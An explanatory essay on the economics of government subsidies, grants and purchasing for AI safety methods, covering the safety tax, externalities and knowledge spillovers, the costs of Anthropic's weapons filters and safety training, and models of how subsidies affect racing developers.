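# Government subsidies and research funding for the adoption of AI safety technologies

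## Why developers adopt fewer safety methods than society would want

Governments can make artificial intelligence (AI) safer by funding research into safety methods, paying companies to use them, or buying safer systems for their own departments. A safety method is any technique, tool or practice that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system. The economic case for this public spending starts with the fact that a developer spends money, computing power and time on a safety method, while many of the people the method protects are neither the developer nor its customers.

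A filter built by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the mismatch. It screens users' messages and the model's answers, and blocks material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but it also raised computing costs by 23.7% and slightly increased refusals of harmless questions. A student who wants help with chemistry homework faces both drawbacks and gains almost nothing, while the people a weapon might otherwise injure benefit without paying Anthropic.

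Suppose a filter costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents, on average, $50 million of harm, of which the developer would have borne $2 million through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer saves $8 million by leaving the filter off, while society as a whole loses a net $40 million.

Anthropic did run its filter. It also switched on its stronger weapons-related safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had determined that the model required them, and it later credited its written safety policy with pushing it to develop the filter. Some developers, then, will bear a cost that they could not justify on financial grounds alone. It is unclear how many will do so, or for how long if their competitors do not.

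### The safety tax

Researchers use the metaphor "safety tax" or "alignment tax" for the extra cost of building and running a safer AI system instead of an equally useful but less safe one. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. If the tax is zero, the safer system performs just as well, so nobody has a reason to deploy the less safe one. If the tax is total, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness, so developers can only choose between an unsafe system and none. Markovial and Dakara expect real cases to fall between these extremes.

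According to an EA Forum entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the "alignment tax", the money, time or performance that developers give up to make an AI system aligned. One is to get developers to accept the tax, either by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

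A grant that covers half the running cost of a filter shifts that half to taxpayers without lowering the total. Research, when it succeeds, lowers the total. Anthropic's engineers later added a detector that needs very little computation, because it reuses work the model already does, and sent only the exchanges it found suspicious to a more demanding classifier. The extra computation fell to about 1%, which would leave little for a subsidy to cover. Subsidies can also lower costs indirectly, because engineers may find cheaper ways to run a method as it becomes widely used.

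### Two market failures

*A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) is the classic account of why markets undersupply technology of this kind. It deals with pollution control and separates two problems that people often treat as one.

One reason is that developers do not pay for all the harm they cause. Similarly, a factory owner who pays for labour and steel has a financial reason to use them sparingly, but no such reason to limit smoke if the neighbours bear the damage. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality.

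A developer's incentive to adopt safety methods depends on who gets hurt when its AI fails. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that when a chatbot invents a company policy, the business using it suffers, and the developer that fixes the fault wins customers. Competition therefore encourages a good deal of safety work. It does much less to prevent rare catastrophes, because a slightly smaller chance of disaster is hard to sell, and a start-up that must grow fast to keep its investors has little patience for such distant benefits. Liability law could make the developer pay for the harm, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks this limit matters less than the race for market share.

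The evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risk is only suggestive. Trout cites press reports of rushed safety evaluations and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but neither measures what companies spend. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and relied on economic theory and findings from other fields. It also noted that developers may invest more than the theory implies, because a developer that releases risky models may lose its users' trust.

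Developers can underinvest in preventing even everyday errors. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Safety training by the supplier helps every agency, but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates with them, so it may invest too little. The agencies, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The result is theoretical and the model excludes catastrophes, but it suggests that a firm's safety investment depends on its position in the supply chain as well as its goodwill.

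The other market failure is the knowledge spillover. A developer that works out a cheaper filter pays for all the research, and then competitors read the paper, hire the engineers or copy the idea. Patents give only partial protection, and competition passes some of the remaining gain to customers through lower prices. Spillovers matter most for exploratory work, where the costs come early and the product is an idea. Trout observes that companies have extensively refined established techniques at their own expense, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, but regards public grants as essential for research into quite different ways of building safe systems. In theory, firms competing for the same prize can also spend too much on research in total. Jaffe and colleagues interpret the evidence on research in general as showing that spillovers outweigh this effect.

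The spillover from safety methods is unusual because the public wants it to happen. If a competitor copies a good weapons filter, more people are safe. Stronger patents would reward the inventor but slow the copying, whereas a grant for published research funds the work and leaves everyone free to use it.

The two failures call for different instruments. A charge on harm gives developers a reason to want safety methods, but competitors still take much of the benefit from whoever invents one. A research grant makes up for that loss, but developers still pay nothing for the harm they cause, so they may not adopt a finished method that raises their costs. A Grist article on climate policy states the principle as two instruments for two failures, and reports that studies have repeatedly found a carbon price combined with research support to be more cost-effective than either alone. The instruments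 also reinforce each other, because a charge on harm raises the return on a safety method, and an inventor who keeps only a fraction of that return will work harder when it is larger.

### Why rivals do not simply agree

If every developer accepted the same safety tax, none would fall behind the others because of it. Such an agreement is part of what Christiano means by coordination. It would cost the public very little, but it faces several obstacles.

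Each company gains by being careless while its competitors are careful. Customers and voters tend to judge an industry as a whole, so a careless firm can benefit from its competitors' good reputation until an accident ruins it for all of them. American nuclear operators learned this from the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979 and then founded a body that inspects plants and grades their operators. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But it took an accident to bring it about, and a federal regulator with the power to revoke licences backed it. The AI companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, is still far from resembling that body, and antitrust law limits the agreements competitors can make with each other.

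In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), restraint by one laboratory achieves far less than a rule that binds them all. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

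States face the same difficulty, with no regulator above them. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, a 2020 paper, draws on treaties on climate, timber and fisheries, where compliance was hard to monitor and enforce because the parties were sovereign. A government that burdens only its own developers may fear handing the lead to another country.

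Safety methods are also harder to check than tonnes of carbon dioxide. To check a weapons filter, inspectors would have to confirm that it runs on all the relevant traffic, that it stops current attacks, and that the developer has not loosened it since the last inspection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. There were no standardised external audits of the companies' voluntary safety frameworks, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments had found that companies kept them unevenly.

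### Payments, mandates and taxes

A single government that does not want to wait for an agreement can require a safety method by law (a mandate), charge developers for the harm or risk they create (a tax), or pay them to be safer. Most economists would start with a tax. Jaffe and colleagues say this about climate change, then give reasons why governments so often choose payments instead.

Politics is one reason governments choose subsidies, because the benefits go to a few recipients who notice and lobby for them, while the costs are spread thinly over all taxpayers. Another reason is credibility. A government could announce today that it will tax harm heavily in ten years, and in principle companies would start their research now, but they have good reason to doubt that a later government will keep the promise. The government can commit research money immediately. And where a government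 has put off the better policy, as the United States had with carbon pricing in 2004, technology support may be one of the few options left. Jaffe and colleagues call this a second-best argument and accept it if the benefits of the support exceed its costs.

AI makes taxes and mandates harder to design. A tax on risk would depend on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. A mandate has to define what is safe enough while safety methods are still changing. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises safety, but a strict one cuts profits, which may slow the adoption of AI or drive the supplier out of the market. A subsidy avoids that last problem and leaves domestic firms no worse off against foreign ones. Governments would still need to check claims, since a developer can claim money for a filter that does very little, but the subsidy gives developers a reason to share their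 records.

Economists' standard reply is to charge developers for the harm they do to outsiders instead of subsidizing safety. In the earlier hypothetical, either such a charge or a subsidy of a little over $8 million would persuade the developer to run the filter. But suppose the filtered system still does $5 million of harm to outsiders each year. Under the charge, the developer pays for that harm too, so it either raises its prices, which reduces use of the system, or looks for something better than the filter. Under the subsidy, the developer pays nothing for the remaining harm, and taxpayers fund the $8 million subsidy.

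Jaffe and colleagues likewise object that subsidies for clean equipment give nobody a reason to use dirty equipment less. They add that much of the money can go to people who would have bought the clean equipment anyway. In AI, a subsidy for Anthropic's first filter would have paid for something the company did without one. This waste is greatest for methods already in wide use and smaller for new and expensive ones, which is an argument for subsidizing methods that few developers have adopted. A government that backs one method too firmly may also entrench it and hold back a better one.

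The objection is strong against subsidies that replace a workable rule or charge. It is much weaker where neither is available, which is closer to the current situation for AI catastrophes. Even then, as Jaffe and colleagues warn, technology policy becomes costly when governments use it instead of pricing the harm.

### From invention to use

Jaffe and colleagues divide technological change into innovation, which runs from the research idea to a working product, and adoption, in which the product gradually replaces older ones. For AI, it also helps to distinguish adoption from deployment. Researchers invent a safety method when they find it and show that it works. A developer adopts the method by building it into its own systems, and deploys it by running it where harm could occur. The gap between adopting and deploying is easy to overlook in software, because a company can have a safeguard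 that covers only part of what the company does.

OpenAI, for example, had long monitored its internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It widened the coverage in the weeks after a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to all outside use that involves tools, and reported that this took a significant amount of computing power. Anthropic's first filter also required extra computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on a more efficient version, names this and refusals as limits on how practical the original was to deploy.

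Public money can support any of these stages, in two basic forms. Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for work before results exist, so the government bears the loss if the work fails. Pull funding, such as a prize or a commitment to buy a product that meets a stated standard, pays for results, so the developer bears the risk until it delivers. (Economists also use "demand-pull" more loosely for any policy that raises the return on an invention, including a pollution tax.) An adoption subsidy is a payment or tax reduction for putting a safety method into use.

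Whichever form of funding a government chooses, it has to ask what its money changed. Additionality is the part of a subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy. Crowding out occurs when public money replaces private spending that companies would have made anyway. If a government pays ten developers to run a filter and seven of them would have run it unpaid, it has gained only three filters, and each has cost more than three times the payment per developer.

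## What a safety method costs the developer that adopts it

A government needs to know what the safety tax consists of before it can pay part of it. Jan Leike, then a leader of the alignment team at OpenAI, offered a useful starting division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). He had in mind the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. He separated the performance tax (the aligned model does some tasks worse), the development tax (researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers) and the time-to-deployment tax (the months between having a raw model and one fit to release).

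Subsidies require a slightly finer division than Leike's. His performance tax covers several costs that affect a developer's finances in different ways. A filter that runs on every query adds to the computing bill, whereas a model that reasons less well or refuses legitimate requests loses customers. His development tax includes both money and staff time, and a government can supply money much more easily than experienced researchers.

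Leike also suggested a way to express lost performance in money. Suppose a safer model scores lower on some task but catches up if it can try twice and submit the better attempt. Each query then takes twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. If only one task in ten needs extra attempts, and each of those needs four attempts in all, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts the first attempt as an extra.) The conversion helps a government because computing has a market price. It doesn't work when no amount of extra computing restores the lost ability.

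### Lost performance

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions, the model's performance fell on some tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The team started with GPT-3, which simply continued whatever text it received. Contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. A separate model learned to predict those rankings, and the team then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that would rank highly. The resulting model did worse than the original GPT-3 on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English.

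OpenAI recovered most of the lost test performance by mixing text from GPT-3's original training into the new training. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point was simpler, but never fully restored the reading scores. The commercial loss was probably smaller than the test results imply, because such tests favour classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use of OpenAI's models.

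Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples. They compared two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning before the answer. They then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer.

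Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4% accuracy on the tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the harmful questions. Training with SafeChain reduced accuracy to 56.3% and harmful answers to 30.8%. DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% scored by the ordinary language model that other researchers had turned into this reasoning model. On eight high-end processors, the training took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain. A computing grant would have covered this trivial expense but would not have restored the lost accuracy, which with DirectRefusal was about half the original score.

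Huang and colleagues used a deliberately simplified procedure on fairly small models, so the figures are a poor guide to what a large developer would lose. The figures also varied a good deal. SafeChain lowered the score of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by only one percentage point on GPQA, a science test, but the model's harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer.

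Researchers have since looked for procedures that weaken reasoning less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several, such as using safety examples with shorter reasoning or freezing the parameters that reasoning most depends on. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method that aims to add safety without reducing general ability by selecting moderately difficult examples and training the model with rewards that a program can verify. The reasoning tax therefore depends on the procedure a developer chooses, and a government that based its payment on 2025 results could soon overpay.

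### Computing power and refused requests

A filter leaves the model unchanged, so its effects are easier to isolate. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated that Anthropic's first weapons filter added 23.7% in computing overhead. They applied estimated costs per token (a word or part of a word) to a random sample of real queries and assumed an efficient implementation, so the figure may differ from what Anthropic actually spent. They also ran the filter on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, where it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

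That version covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the same methods to rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic. An early prototype with these broader rules had refused about 44%, too much for a commercial product. The engineers lowered the rate by adding many more descriptions of harmless content, adjusting the thresholds and varying the training examples more.

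*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the earlier generation, which the team rebuilt for the purpose, with three newer designs:

| Design | Computing overhead (earlier generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation, with separate checks on question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, costlier one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
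| Detector inside the model first, then a classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% |

An overhead 3.5% as large as the original 23.7% would be about 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for the final design. That figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, one of Anthropic's more expensive models, and the same filter would presumably add a larger percentage to the cost of running a less expensive one. A good part of the saving came from general engineering. A newer underlying model and a more efficient pipeline cut the cost of the classifier that reads both sides of the conversation to a third of what it had been, before the engineers added a first stage that uses less compute.

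The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the 0.38% in the 2025 paper with the 0.05% of a month's traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the new filter would have refused. The drop is a little under a third when the new filter is compared with the rebuilt earlier one. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two before it, but uses much less computing.

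For a service with a million requests a day, 0.38% means 3,800 refusals and 0.05% means 500. It is unknown how much business a developer loses because of them. Leike mentions OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which was released with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely, but they also differed in other ways, and Leike treats the case as only a correlation.

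### Development, staff and delay

The extra training for the largest version of InstructGPT took less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for training on the sample answers and 60 for training on the rankings, against 3,640 for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a quadrillion calculations per second.) Leike's rough guess is that the whole development cost, including researchers and raters, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's. If he is about right, most of the cost beyond that computing must have gone on people, data and experiments.

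He adds that most of this cost doesn't depend on the size of the model. A small developer that builds its own safety training therefore pays about as much as a large one, but has less revenue. Published code and data would help such a developer more than a payment proportional to its computing.

Skilled people may be the scarcest input. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which improves one filter against one class of harm, has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. They did not all work on it full time, but few companies could spare that many specialists. Paying outsiders to attack the 2025 prototype was easier. Anthropic invited 405 people and spent $95,000.

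Delay costs a developer the revenue from customers who would have paid for the less safe model in the meantime. According to Leike, turning the raw GPT-3 model into an assistant took OpenAI about nine months. By 2022 his team could do the same steps in three months by reusing code and data. He did not expect this speedup to carry over to much more capable models. Once a model does work that people struggle to check, developers must first build new tools for judging its answers.

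### What the computing would otherwise have done

When chips are scarce, the market price of an hour of computing understates the opportunity cost to a developer of spending that hour on safety, which is the value of its best alternative use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic says that it divides one pool of computing among research, customers and internal uses, and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When demand exceeds capacity, more computing for safety leaves less for other uses.

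Gan models where the computing for additional safety research should come from. In the model, a laboratory devotes 50% of its computing to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. With that split, it takes 18 months to get from an automated programmer to a system that outperforms top human experts. A regulator wants more safety research but limits how much service customers may lose.

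If the computing comes from the share used to serve customers, new models arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the computing behind it, so the loss in value is proportionally smaller than the cut in computing. When the customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%, the service loses 1 − √(35.2/45), or about 11.5%, of its value over the 18 months. Safety research then has nearly 15% of the computing, about three times its original share.

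If the developer takes the computing from capability research, current customers keep their share but every later model is late. The slowdown is again less than proportional to the cut. A laboratory that halves the share of computing it gives to research works at about 71% of its former pace on a given amount of hardware, and it finishes only 4.1 months late because its stock of chips keeps growing. Customers wait longer both for better models and for the computing that capability research no longer needs once the frontier is finished.

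The source that takes less service from customers for the same reduction in risk therefore depends on how much they gain when the laboratory finishes. In Gan's baseline, that source is customers' own computing if they would receive more than 63.5% of all computing afterwards, and capability research if they would receive less. If customers can use all the computing that research releases, cumulative risk falls by 0.084 for each unit of service they give up when the computing comes from them, and by 0.062 when it comes from research. If they can use none of it, the figure for research rises to 0.111, because delay then deprives them of little service.

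The result also depends on how much of the computing budget research already takes. Gan reports that at least 73% of one laboratory's spending on computing in 2026 went to purposes other than serving paying customers. In the model, once research takes more than 64% of the budget, it becomes the cheaper source of computing, even if customers could use all the computing it frees up.

These numbers come from a single author's calibrated scenario. Gan takes the main risk judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the results as conditional on them. The model measures what customers lose and leaves out prices and competitors' reactions. A company that hopes to win the market by finishing first would value its research computing more highly than Gan's regulator does, so a government that reimbursed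 only the market price of the chips could leave much of the company's real cost uncovered.

### Safety methods that improve the product

Some safety methods make money for the developer. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, the raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Companies don't need a subsidy to adopt a method like that, and by 2022 Leike named assistants from several developers that used similar training.

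It is debatable how much of this was a gain in safety, since the raters liked a model that did what they asked. The model also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when it was supposed to answer from a given text (21% of the time against 41%), which is both safer and more useful. It wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but not without that instruction, and it was no less biased. Leike notes that the preference figures don't account for content restrictions, which may carry their own tax.

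No one seems to have counted the safety methods whose benefits to developers offset their drawbacks, and researchers disagree even about single methods. *SafeChain* reports that training on its data improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues, who used a sample of that data, found losses on all three of theirs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, and notes that even the better methods leave a slight one. *SAVeR$^2$* allows for a tax of zero. Researchers who propose a new method have an interest in reporting a small tax, and some safety scores rise simply because a model has become more capable.

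This evidence is thin, but it suggests that methods that help a model do what its user wants often make the model more valuable, while methods that refuse users or watch for rare misuse usually cost the developer something, though that cost can become very small. Subsidies can do more for the second group, since companies already have a commercial reason to adopt the first.

### Which costs a subsidy can cover

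Computing is the easiest cost for a government to cover, because it has a price and the developer can meter it. But reimbursing Anthropic for the full 23.7% overhead would have weakened its incentive to cut that overhead to 1%. A fixed sum for each query that a filter checks would let the developer keep what it saves. Money also can't quickly relieve a shortage of chips. Gan cites a laboratory that buys most of its computing under multi-year contracts signed well in advance, so a grant paid today would compensate it for displaced work without giving it more chips this year.

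Lost performance is harder to compensate. The government would have to compare the safer model with a less safe version that the developer never sells. The developer would probably run the tests, and it gains by exaggerating the difference. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers switch easily. A company can tolerate a much higher tax on systems it uses only for its own safety research. In his example, if AI systems could do the safety work for a new model at 1% of the model's development cost, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

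A subsidy can replace the sales a developer loses during a three-month delay, but a company that expects to lose its lead in that time may turn down any sum a government would plausibly offer. Shared tools and test data could shorten the delay. Subsidies also can't quickly fix a staff shortage. If a government pays every developer to hire safety researchers when there are few to hire, the developers will bid against each other for them, and much of the money will go into higher salaries until universities and companies have trained more.

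## How subsidies change behaviour when developers are racing

Suppose that two competing developers can each adopt a safety method that costs 10 a year. Adoption is worth 4 to the developer that adopts and 8 to its rival, perhaps because an accident at either company would drive customers away from both. What one developer gains or loses each year depends on both decisions:

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
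|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts | 4 + 8 − 10 = +2 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Developer does not adopt | +8 | 0 |

A developer is better off by 6 without the method, whatever its rival does. So neither adopts it and both end up with nothing, although each would gain 2 if both adopted it. Even if they signed an agreement to adopt it, each would gain 6 by breaking the agreement.

A subsidy slightly above 6 makes adoption each developer's best choice, so neither has to trust the other. A subsidy of 5 achieves nothing, because adoption still loses money. Research that cuts the cost of the method from 10 to below 4 works just as well. The research may fail, but if it succeeds it may be cheaper than subsidies, which cost taxpayers a little over 12 every year for two developers and over 60 for ten. The government pays for the research only once, however many developers use the result.

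### Breakthrough technologies and climate treaties

Governments have a similar problem with greenhouse gases, because each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with all the others. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty must therefore enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy.

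Two years earlier, in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, he had concluded that countries would generally not do better with a treaty to develop and adopt a new technology. The exception was technology with increasing returns, which becomes more worthwhile to each user as others adopt it. A common format for reporting AI incidents might have this property, but a weapons filter probably doesn't.

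Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion than Barrett by letting the cost of adopting the technology fall as countries spend more on research. Barrett had treated that cost as fixed. In their model, each country that adopts creates a benefit of 1 for itself and 1 for every other country. A country will therefore adopt without a treaty once the cost is no more than 1, just as the two developers adopt once their cost is below 4.

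Suppose research spending of M is needed to bring the cost of adoption down to 1, and N countries split this spending equally. Each country gains N from everyone's adoption, pays 1 to adopt and contributes M/N to the research, so its net gain is N − 1 − M/N. With ten countries, no country loses as long as the research costs at most 90. No country gains by contributing less, because total spending would then be below M and no country would adopt.

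The countries may not reach this outcome, since nobody funding the research is also an equilibrium. If the research costs more than N(N − 1), the only stable coalition achieves very little, as Barrett concluded. Countries can also spend too much on research, when a group of them could do better by spending less and agreeing to adopt at a higher cost.

A single government can fund AI safety research without waiting for others to contribute, and developers can use a published method even in countries that would never sign a treaty. Research has already made Anthropic's weapons filter much cheaper to run, but it is unknown whether the filter is worth its remaining cost to a typical developer.

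### A model of the race

Each developer in the two-firm example decides only whether to adopt. A real one also decides how hard to compete, and it may spend a subsidy on getting ahead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled this choice. Each of their developers buys computing power at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). Two equations describe what the computing produces:

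p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

p is the performance of the system, and B is the developer's productivity in turning computing into performance. The exponent β gives the returns to scale. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the computing to double performance. A and α are the corresponding productivity and returns to scale for safety. s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

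The remaining parameter, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A high θ means a steep safety tax. θ can be negative if better performance makes safety easier to achieve. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ may be low where only safe systems sell, as with self-driving cars.

The developers compete directly for first place, unlike the supplier and its customers in Tsoy's model. A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance. The winner receives a prize of 1, but only if no disaster occurs. If one does occur, every developer pays a disaster cost d, whoever caused it. With σ as the probability that there is no disaster, a developer's expected payoff is:

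σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race. Suppose two evenly matched developers each have safety odds of 9, meaning a 90% chance of not causing a disaster. The probability that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Each developer is equally likely to win. If winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a developer and a disaster means a loss of 1, its expected payoff is (0.5 × 0.81) − 0.19 = 0.215 before it pays for its computing. In an alternative version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

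### Cheaper computing for everyone

A government might subsidise computing for all developers in the hope that they can then afford more safety. Jensen and colleagues model this policy and find that when the developers are identical, it raises safety only if extra spending on safety reduces risk faster than extra spending on performance increases it.

Substituting the first equation into the second shows why. The odds of safety are proportional to Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ), so multiplying both kinds of computing by c multiplies the odds by c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, increasing both inputs by the same factor raises the odds when θ is below 1 and lowers them when θ is above 1. Doubling both inputs multiplies the odds by 2^0.25, or about 1.19, when θ is 0.5, and by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84, when θ is 1.5. For the two developers with odds of 9, the chance of a disaster would fall from 19% to 16.4%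 in the first case and rise to 22% in the second.

Developers could avoid the second outcome by devoting a larger share of their computing to safety. With θ at 1.5, a developer that doubles its computing for performance must multiply its computing for safety by about 2.8 to keep the same odds. In the equilibria that Jensen and colleagues calculated, developers don't shift that much computing to safety, because doing so would lower each one's chance of finishing first.

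Conversely, if θ is above the dividing line, more expensive computing makes the race safer. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, presents this as a restatement of the idea that slower AI development may be safer. A government that makes computing cheap for everyone as a safety policy is therefore assuming that θ is below the dividing line.

### Subsidising one developer

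If a government subsidises computing for only one developer, the effect on safety depends on the size of the subsidy. As the price that developer pays for computing approaches zero, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100%. Its rivals can no longer compete in practice, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend its computing on safety. But unless θ is fairly low, a small subsidy reduces safety, because it puts the rivals only a little behind and they may try to catch up by neglecting safety.

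The result for very large subsidies has limited practical use. It requires a government to create a near-monopoly, and the model leaves out how that would harm customers. The model also assumes that the size of the prize doesn't depend on performance. If developers value more advanced AI for its own sake, the favoured developer will still give some attention to performance, even without serious rivals.

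The effect of a moderate subsidy on safety depends on who receives it. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one twice as productive as the other at creating performance, and a subsidy that halves the recipient's price. At moderately high values of θ, the safest choice is to subsidise only the more productive developer, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it. At higher values, the safest choice is to subsidise nobody, though subsidising only the more productive developer is still better than subsidising its rival or both. At low values, if any developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the less productive one, because a wider gap would push that developer to cut corners. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the more productive developer is the better recipient whenever θ is above −1.

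In the model, subsidising the more cautious developer often backfires. When Jensen and colleagues measure caution by how bad a developer thinks a disaster would be, they find that subsidising the less cautious one is better under many assumptions. A subsidy to the cautious developer leads its reckless rival to take more risks, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for them. A subsidy to the reckless developer takes some pressure off it, while its cautious rival gives up less safety to keep up.

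The answer changes if the cautious developer is the one that believes safety is hard to achieve, and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. It is then better to subsidise the cautious developer if its rival thinks safety is almost trivial to achieve. If their beliefs differ only moderately, subsidising the rival may do more good.

How subsidies change behaviour in a race depends largely on how developers act when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people playing in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance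 of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but a winner who had played unsafe could lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe choices to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Players did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The other findings are exploratory, and the clearest is that players copied each other. When the race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds of that player choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

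Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. This fits the worry about small subsidies, but the evidence is weak. The effect of race position was barely significant in the fullest model (p = 0.048) and not significant when the model left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). Nobody in the experiment received a subsidy, and online volunteers may behave differently from the managers of an AI company.

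### Payments for safety and penalties for its absence

Developers can use cheap computing for either safety or speed, so the natural remedy is to attach conditions. In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of follow-up work with Trager and Emery-Xu, Jensen compares three policies. A government can subsidise only the computing that developers use for safety. It can subsidise all of a developer's spending, but only if an auditor certifies that the developer's plans meet a safety threshold. Or it can offer no subsidy and penalise developers that fail the audit.

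Safety-only subsidies, certified subsidies and penalties generally promote safety better than subsidies that developers can spend as they like. Certified subsidies and penalties can also cost significantly less than safety-only subsidies and produce significantly more safety.

In the payoff formula, a developer collects the prize only if there is no disaster, so first place is worth more as the race becomes safer. This may be one reason why safety-only subsidies are weaker. A developer that receives cheap safety computing has a new reason to buy performance as well, and if θ is positive, the extra performance undoes some of the safety. A certified subsidy prevents this because the developer must still meet the threshold after it has adjusted its plans. The threshold also helps when subsidies favour companies that look responsible, since those companies may become less careful once they have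 the money.

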